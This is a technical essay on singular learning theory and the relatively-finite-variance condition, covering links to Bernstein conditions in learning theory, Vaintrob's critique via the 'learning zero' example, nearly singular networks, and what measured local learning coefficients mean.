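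For small networks, idle units are less of a threat than this suggests. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of tanh units with bias terms, and the best fit leaves one unit idle. Giving that unit a tiny output weight of either sign can't lower the loss, so the residual has zero overlap with tanh(b·x + c) for every allowed b and c. Sums of such functions can approximate any continuous function, so the residual must be zero and the truth must be realizable. So if the truth is unrealizable, the best fit uses every unit, which supports the earlier worry that realistic networks have little spare capacity. The argument doesn't cover networks without bias terms (such as the tanh network fitted to the parabola), deeper networks, or two units that have become copies of each other.

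### The same condition in learning theory

Statisticians studying how fast learning algorithms converge had been using a version of this condition before Watanabe's 2010 paper, which cites none of that work. Bartlett and Mendelson (2006), in *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, call a set of functions a (β, B)-Bernstein class if every function f in it satisfies

E[f²] ≤ B·(E[f])^β,

with β between 0 and 1. If f is the log density ratio and β = 1, this is relatively finite variance. They also note that it holds for convex classes if the loss is bounded, Lipschitz (limited in how steeply it can change) and uniformly convex.

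*A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) shows why the condition speeds up learning. If an algorithm picks the function with the lowest loss on a sample of size n, its excess loss is at most about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the difference in loss between its choice and the best function. If σ is constant, this bound shrinks like 1/√n. If σ² is at most a constant times the excess loss, substituting this into the bound and solving improves the rate to 1/n.

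*Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues, 2015) gives the rate for a general β as n^(−1/(2−β)). In the 2010 example, E[f²] is about a² and K is a⁴/2, so E[f²] is proportional to K^(1/2). That gives β = 1/2 and a rate of n^(−2/3), which is Watanabe's exponent. When β is below 1, multiplying the rate by n gives the order of the change in free energy.

| Case | β | Order of the change in loss | Leading change in free energy |
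|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively finite variance | 1 | 1/n | λ log n |
| The 2010 example | 1/2 | n^(−2/3) | order n^(1/3) |
| Two different best fits | 0 | n^(−1/2) | order n^(1/2) |

Only the exponents agree. The learning theorems mostly give upper bounds for bounded losses, while Gaussian log loss is unbounded and Watanabe computes actual averages for Bayesian prediction. Still, both results come from comparing nK with noise of size √n·K^(β/2).

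For bounded losses, van Erven and colleagues prove that the condition fails completely only in the bottom row. If the best fit is essentially unique, the variance shrinks to zero along with the excess loss. Otherwise, the condition gives nothing better than the slow rate. Under Watanabe's assumptions, the loss is analytic and W is compact, so the Łojasiewicz inequality also guarantees some β above zero whenever the optimum is essentially unique. The free energy may then differ from the usual formula, but by less than order √n.

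Learning can be fast even when the condition fails. Van Erven and colleagues give the example of estimating the mean of a Gaussian when the mean can be any real number. The truth is realizable and the estimate has an expected excess loss of exactly 1/(2n), yet no constant B works for β = 1, because the mean square is too large for very bad parameters. Watanabe's compact parameter set excludes those parameters. Ties between best fits are also less harmful than the table suggests. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) uses a variant of the condition, due to Vladimir Koltchinskii, that allows several best fits and still gives the 1/n rate. Nagayasu and Watanabe similarly assume the condition separately around each best fit. An algorithm can quickly learn one of two equally good answers, even though the free energy depends on both.

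Learning theorists have also asked how common the bad truths are when the class isn't convex. *Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes* (Mendelson and Williamson, 2002) obtains fast rates for "most" targets, with bounds that depend on the target's distance from the points with more than one best fit. *Obtaining fast error rates in nonconvex situations* (Mendelson, 2008) shows that, under mild assumptions, a Bernstein-type condition holds for every reasonable fixed target. But *Lower Bounds for the Empirical Minimization Algorithm* (Mendelson, 2008) proves that, under mild geometric assumptions, picking the function with the lowest sample loss cannot beat the 1/√n rate uniformly over all targets. These results are compatible for the same reason that ε mattered above. Any fixed target away from a tie eventually gets the fast rate, but at every sample size some targets are too close to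 a tie to have reached it.

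## How Murfet, Hoogland and their critics judge the fit to deep learning

The researchers who brought singular learning theory to deep learning do not claim that real networks meet the realizability assumption. In their 2020 preprint, Murfet and colleagues say that realizability is critical and that unrealizable true distributions need "modifications to the theory", and they refer the reader to relatively finite variance. They kept both remarks in the 2022 journal version.

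Hoogland's 2023 post called the theory a prerequisite for any theory of deep learning, but Hoogland was more careful in the comments, writing of the gap that realizability leaves that "we can sometimes fix this, but not always (yet)" and that the role of singularities is exact for Bayesian inference but conjectural for real networks. Murfet added that singular learning theory is not currently a theory of deep learning and that fundamental obstacles may turn up. In the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet still describes the work as trying to see what the theory can show about deep learning and, more recently, about alignment. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, presents it as a way to relate training data to the structures inside a model. Both aims allow for networks that don't match their data exactly, but they require λ to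 be meaningful for those networks.

Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) argues that the theory doesn't explain why networks find functions that generalize when they could fit the same data with functions that don't. Murfet largely agreed that the theory doesn't explain this yet, and saw its value in explaining phase transitions and emergent structure instead. Skalse's criticism doesn't depend on whether realizability holds.

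Dmitry Vaintrob, who has used the theory's measurements in research on neural networks, raises an objection that bears more directly on the theorems. Vaintrob accepts that they are correct and that the free energy of a low-loss region controls how well a Bayesian learner generalizes, but disputes that singularities determine that free energy at any amount of data a network will actually see. A singularity has to be exact in the expected loss, and a small discrepancy can destroy it. Even with an exact singularity, a network has so many parameters that the theory's formula could need an absurd amount of data to become accurate.

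### Learning the zero function

Vaintrob's post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* isolates the problem of data size with an example in which the theory's other assumptions hold. The network has one input, one output and 128 tanh units without biases, so it has 256 weights. The true function is zero, which the network can represent, and the inputs are standard Gaussian.

The loss is then proportional to the mean square of the network's output. Vaintrob splits the output into Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials of increasing degree that are uncorrelated with each other under Gaussian inputs. The mean square of the output is the sum of the squared coefficients. Because tanh is so smooth, the squared coefficient of degree k falls off roughly like e^(−π√k). With n data points, a contribution to the loss well below 1/n makes no visible difference, so only degrees up to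 about (log n/π)² matter. Half of these drop out because tanh is an odd function. Each of the others acts as at most one effective parameter, which is worth 1/2 in λ. So if λ̂ is the learning coefficient one would measure at sample size n,

λ̂ ≤ (log n)²/(4π²), approximately.

Vaintrob took the true λ to be 64, because the output is zero if all 128 output weights are zero, and constraining 128 weights would ordinarily give λ = 64. By the counting rule, λ̂ could not reach 64 until n is around 10²². Vaintrob also ran a sampling experiment in which λ̂ grew roughly as the square of log n, but warns that this kind of sampling is finicky and the measurement could be flawed.

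But 64 is wrong. Watanabe told Vaintrob so by email, a reader pointed it out in the comments, and Vaintrob agreed. Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula gives 5.7 for 128 hidden units.

A volume calculation shows where the small number comes from. Suppose all H input weights b_i are at most s in size. In the Taylor series of the output, the coefficient of x^(2k+1) is proportional to Σ a_i·b_i^(2k+1), which is of order s^(2k+1) at most. For the loss to be below ε, each of these sums has to be below about √ε. Keeping the input weights small costs a factor s^H in volume. Each of the first r sums also needs the output weights to cancel, which costs a factor √ε/s^(2k+1) for k = 0, ..., r−1. If s^(2r+1) = √ε, the later sums are small enough already. The product of all the factors is ε to the power

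(H − r²)/(4r + 2) + r/2 = (H + r² + r)/(4r + 2),

which is the formula by Aoyagi and Watanabe. The best r is close to √H, here 11, and the exponent is 260/46. Vaintrob's 64 comes from making one layer vanish outright, while it is much cheaper in volume to shrink the input weights a little and let the output weights cancel what remains.

The correction weakens the example considerably. At a million data points, λ̂ can be about 4.8 under the counting rule, which isn't far from 5.7. The expected loss of Bayesian prediction, whose excess is roughly λ/n, might therefore follow the theory after a few million data points, a large but not astronomical number for 256 weights.

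Vaintrob replied that the fundamental issue remains for the free energy, and this seems right. The free energy adds up λ̂ over all scales of log n, so the counting rule limits its complexity part to (log n)³/(12π²). At a million data points that is 22, while λ log n is 78. If λ̂ then levels off at 5.7, the shortfall of about 56 never goes away. The theorem permits this, since it allows a bounded term. But λ log n would be ten times as large as the shortfall only at n of about 10⁴³. (The counting ignores constant factors, so all of these numbers are rough.)

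The example also depends on the activation function. The reader who corrected λ noted that in a two-layer linear network λ doesn't grow with the width. The output there is x·Σ a_i·b_i, so only one sum has to cancel, λ is 1/2 at any width, and the delay disappears. Vaintrob agreed, but expects singularities to explain even less in deeper networks with messier data, a judgment not backed by a calculation.

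Defenders of the theory answer that every large-n approximation has this weakness, including many that physicists rely on daily, and that only experiments can show when one is good enough. Watanabe's linear networks matched the theory well at 500 data points, but the largest had only 72 weights. One critic replied that in particular cases you can also calculate whether the supposedly smaller terms really are smaller. In the case of learning zero, those terms are not smaller.

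### Networks that are almost singular

Vaintrob's complaint about exactness brings realizability back in. Apart from the symmetries built into a network, such as rescaling, Vaintrob argues that almost any small change to a loss function removes its singularities. The model y = a²x from the first section shows how. Fitted to the zero function, it has λ = 1/4. Now let the true function be y = −δx for some small positive δ. The model can't represent this, because a² is never negative. With x uniform between −1 and 1, the excess loss is

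K = (a⁴ + 2δa²)/6.

The best parameter is still a = 0, but the loss now curves upward there. The truth is therefore regular, and λ jumps to 1/2 however small δ is. If real data always differ slightly from every function the network can compute, one might expect this to happen everywhere.

The jump appears in λ̂ only when n is large enough, though. The quadratic term dominates only where a² is below 2δ, and the posterior reaches that region when n is about 1/δ², or about a million data points for δ = 0.001. Until then λ̂ stays near 1/4, the value for a different true distribution. The change isn't caused by a failure of relatively finite variance, because the functions the model can compute form a convex set, so the condition holds with a moderate c0 for every δ. The theorem correctly gives 1/2, but 1/4 may be more useful at realistic sample sizes.

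Hoogland gave a similar answer to a reader who had computed the Hessian of a small tanh network's loss at its minimum. The Hessian had zero eigenvalues, which disappeared when the reader added weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. Hoogland agreed that the penalty breaks the symmetries but expected the singularities of the unpenalized loss to still have a large effect. In the example above, a penalty proportional to a² adds the same kind of term as the shift in the truth, and Hoogland's expectation is correct up to a sample size that depends on the penalty's strength.

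This defense works only if there is a gap between the nearly flat directions and the clearly curved ones. Vaintrob gives a case without one, a two-layer linear network that has to learn a matrix M as the product of its two weight matrices. The network's λ depends on the rank of M, which is the number of nonzero singular values (the factors by which M stretches its main directions). If the inputs and the noise have variance 1, a singular value s can't be distinguished from zero while n is below about 1/s². So if M has a few large singular values and the rest are tiny, λ̂ will stay at the low-rank value over a long range of n.

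According to Vaintrob, the singular values of weight matrices in trained networks fall off gradually, with the i-th one roughly proportional to i^(−α) for α between 0.3 and 0.5. If α = 0.4 and the largest singular value is 1, n data points resolve about n^1.25 singular values, or about 300 at n = 100 and 5,600 at n = 1,000. The count keeps growing until all the matrix's singular values are resolved, so no single λ describes the free energy over any range of n. Vaintrob calls this example particularly damning, but grants that factoring one weight matrix may be a poor model of how a whole network learns.

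Vaintrob also discusses a network that learns to add numbers modulo a prime. Mean-field theory from physics, which treats the neurons as independent draws from one distribution, predicts the network's free energy, and experiments agree with the prediction. The leading term is a fixed amount per neuron, given by an integral over the distribution of the neuron's weights. No single singularity produces this term, and the amount per neuron needn't be a rational number, whereas λ always is.

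Vaintrob still thinks singularities matter at coarse scales and in low-dimensional parts of a network, such as the few frequencies a network uses for modular addition. The post compares them to symmetries in physics, which are rarely exact in real materials but help physicists recognize the important phenomena. In a related paper, Zhongtian Chen and Murfet study how λ̂ changes when one cuts off the finer patterns in the training signal. Vaintrob likes the paper but says it addresses a different problem, because it simplifies the data and still treats the loss landscape as pure geometry.

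### What a measured learning coefficient measures

Most applied work uses neither the theorem nor an exact λ. It uses an estimate of the local learning coefficient at a network's trained weights, w*. Murfet and colleagues describe the idea behind it in terms of temperature. One draws parameters w near w* with probability proportional to e^(−nL_n(w)/T), so a higher temperature T lets them stray to higher losses. If the volume of parameters with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, the total excess loss nK of these draws averages λT. This suggests the estimate

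λ̂ = (average of nL_n(w) − nL_n(w*))/T,

usually with T = log n. For K = a² it gives 1/2 and for K = a⁴ it gives 1/4, in line with the volume calculations.

The recipe for λ̂ uses the true distribution only through the data, so it can be applied to any network. On these grounds, Vaintrob defends λ̂ as a measure of how large the low-loss region is at a given scale, and objects only to calling it the learning coefficient. Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery used it on modular addition and found that it tracks the description length of the algorithm a network has learned, both for networks that generalize and for networks that memorize. This finding is about λ̂ itself and would hold even if relatively finite variance failed.

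Whether λ̂ equals λ is a separate question, and it has mostly been checked in favorable cases. Murfet and colleagues knew of experimental tests of the λ/n law in only one kind of model, reduced rank regression, which is a linear network with a narrow middle layer. In their own first experiment, the network itself, with random weights, generated the true distribution, so the truth was realizable by construction. They trained a small ReLU network and then did Bayesian inference over the 18 weights of its last two layers. The regular theory's Gaussian approximation gave errors at least ten times larger than those of the other methods. This is a good reason to prefer singular theory to regular theory, but it isn't evidence about unrealizable truths.

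Watanabe's linear networks with one and two hidden units are better evidence on that point, since the estimates matched the theory even though the truth was unrealizable. But all the degeneracy there came from the freedom to rescale one layer against the next, which is the mildest kind. A more demanding test would use an unrealizable truth with a known λ well below half the number of non-redundant parameters. The tanh network fitted to the parabola would be a very small example.

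Watanabe's 2010 counterexample, where relatively finite variance fails, shows that λ̂ can differ from the coefficient of log n in the free energy when the theorem does not apply. That coefficient is 1/3 in this example. Sampling with the expected loss, which is roughly what happens when fresh data are unlimited, gives a λ̂ of 1/4, which matches the geometry. Sampling with a fixed set of n data points gives a λ̂ close to 1/2 for large n, because noise moves the minimum of the sample loss away from zero and the loss around the new minimum is an ordinary quadratic bowl.

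When the condition holds, all three numbers agree in the limit. When it fails, λ̂ still describes the shape of whichever loss the researcher sampled, but it no longer gives the complexity penalty or the expected loss on new data. Researchers can therefore track λ̂ during training to detect when something changes inside a network without relying on the theorem. They need the theorem or some substitute for it to infer from a lower λ̂ that a solution has more posterior mass or generalizes better.

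### Testing the condition on a trained network

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of relatively finite variance on a trained network. Such a test should be feasible, since the definition involves only losses on individual data points. A researcher could pick parameters w progressively closer to the trained weights, compute the log density ratio f on held-out data, and check whether the ratio of the mean square of f to its mean levels off.

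The ratio is around 2 or 3 in the small examples that satisfy the condition, but about 140 in the 2010 counterexample when the excess loss is 0.0001. Telling these apart requires estimating a mean of 0.0001 to within a factor of about two, which takes a few million independent data points.

A harder problem is that training seldom stops at a minimum of the expected loss. If some nearby w has a lower expected loss than the trained weights, the mean of f is negative there and the ratio is meaningless. One would have to train for longer, or restrict the test to a subspace in which the trained weights have the lowest expected loss.

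The condition also has to hold for every w near the optimum, so a test along random directions could miss a violation. The test should look for directions that change the network's predictions a lot but its loss very little. The samplers that produce λ̂ might help find them, because they drift furthest where the loss is flattest. Someone could save the individual losses from such a run and compute the ratio with little extra computation. A large and growing ratio would show that the condition fails in practice near those weights. A stable ratio would be weaker evidence that it holds, since the sampler visits only a tiny part of a space with millions of dimensions.
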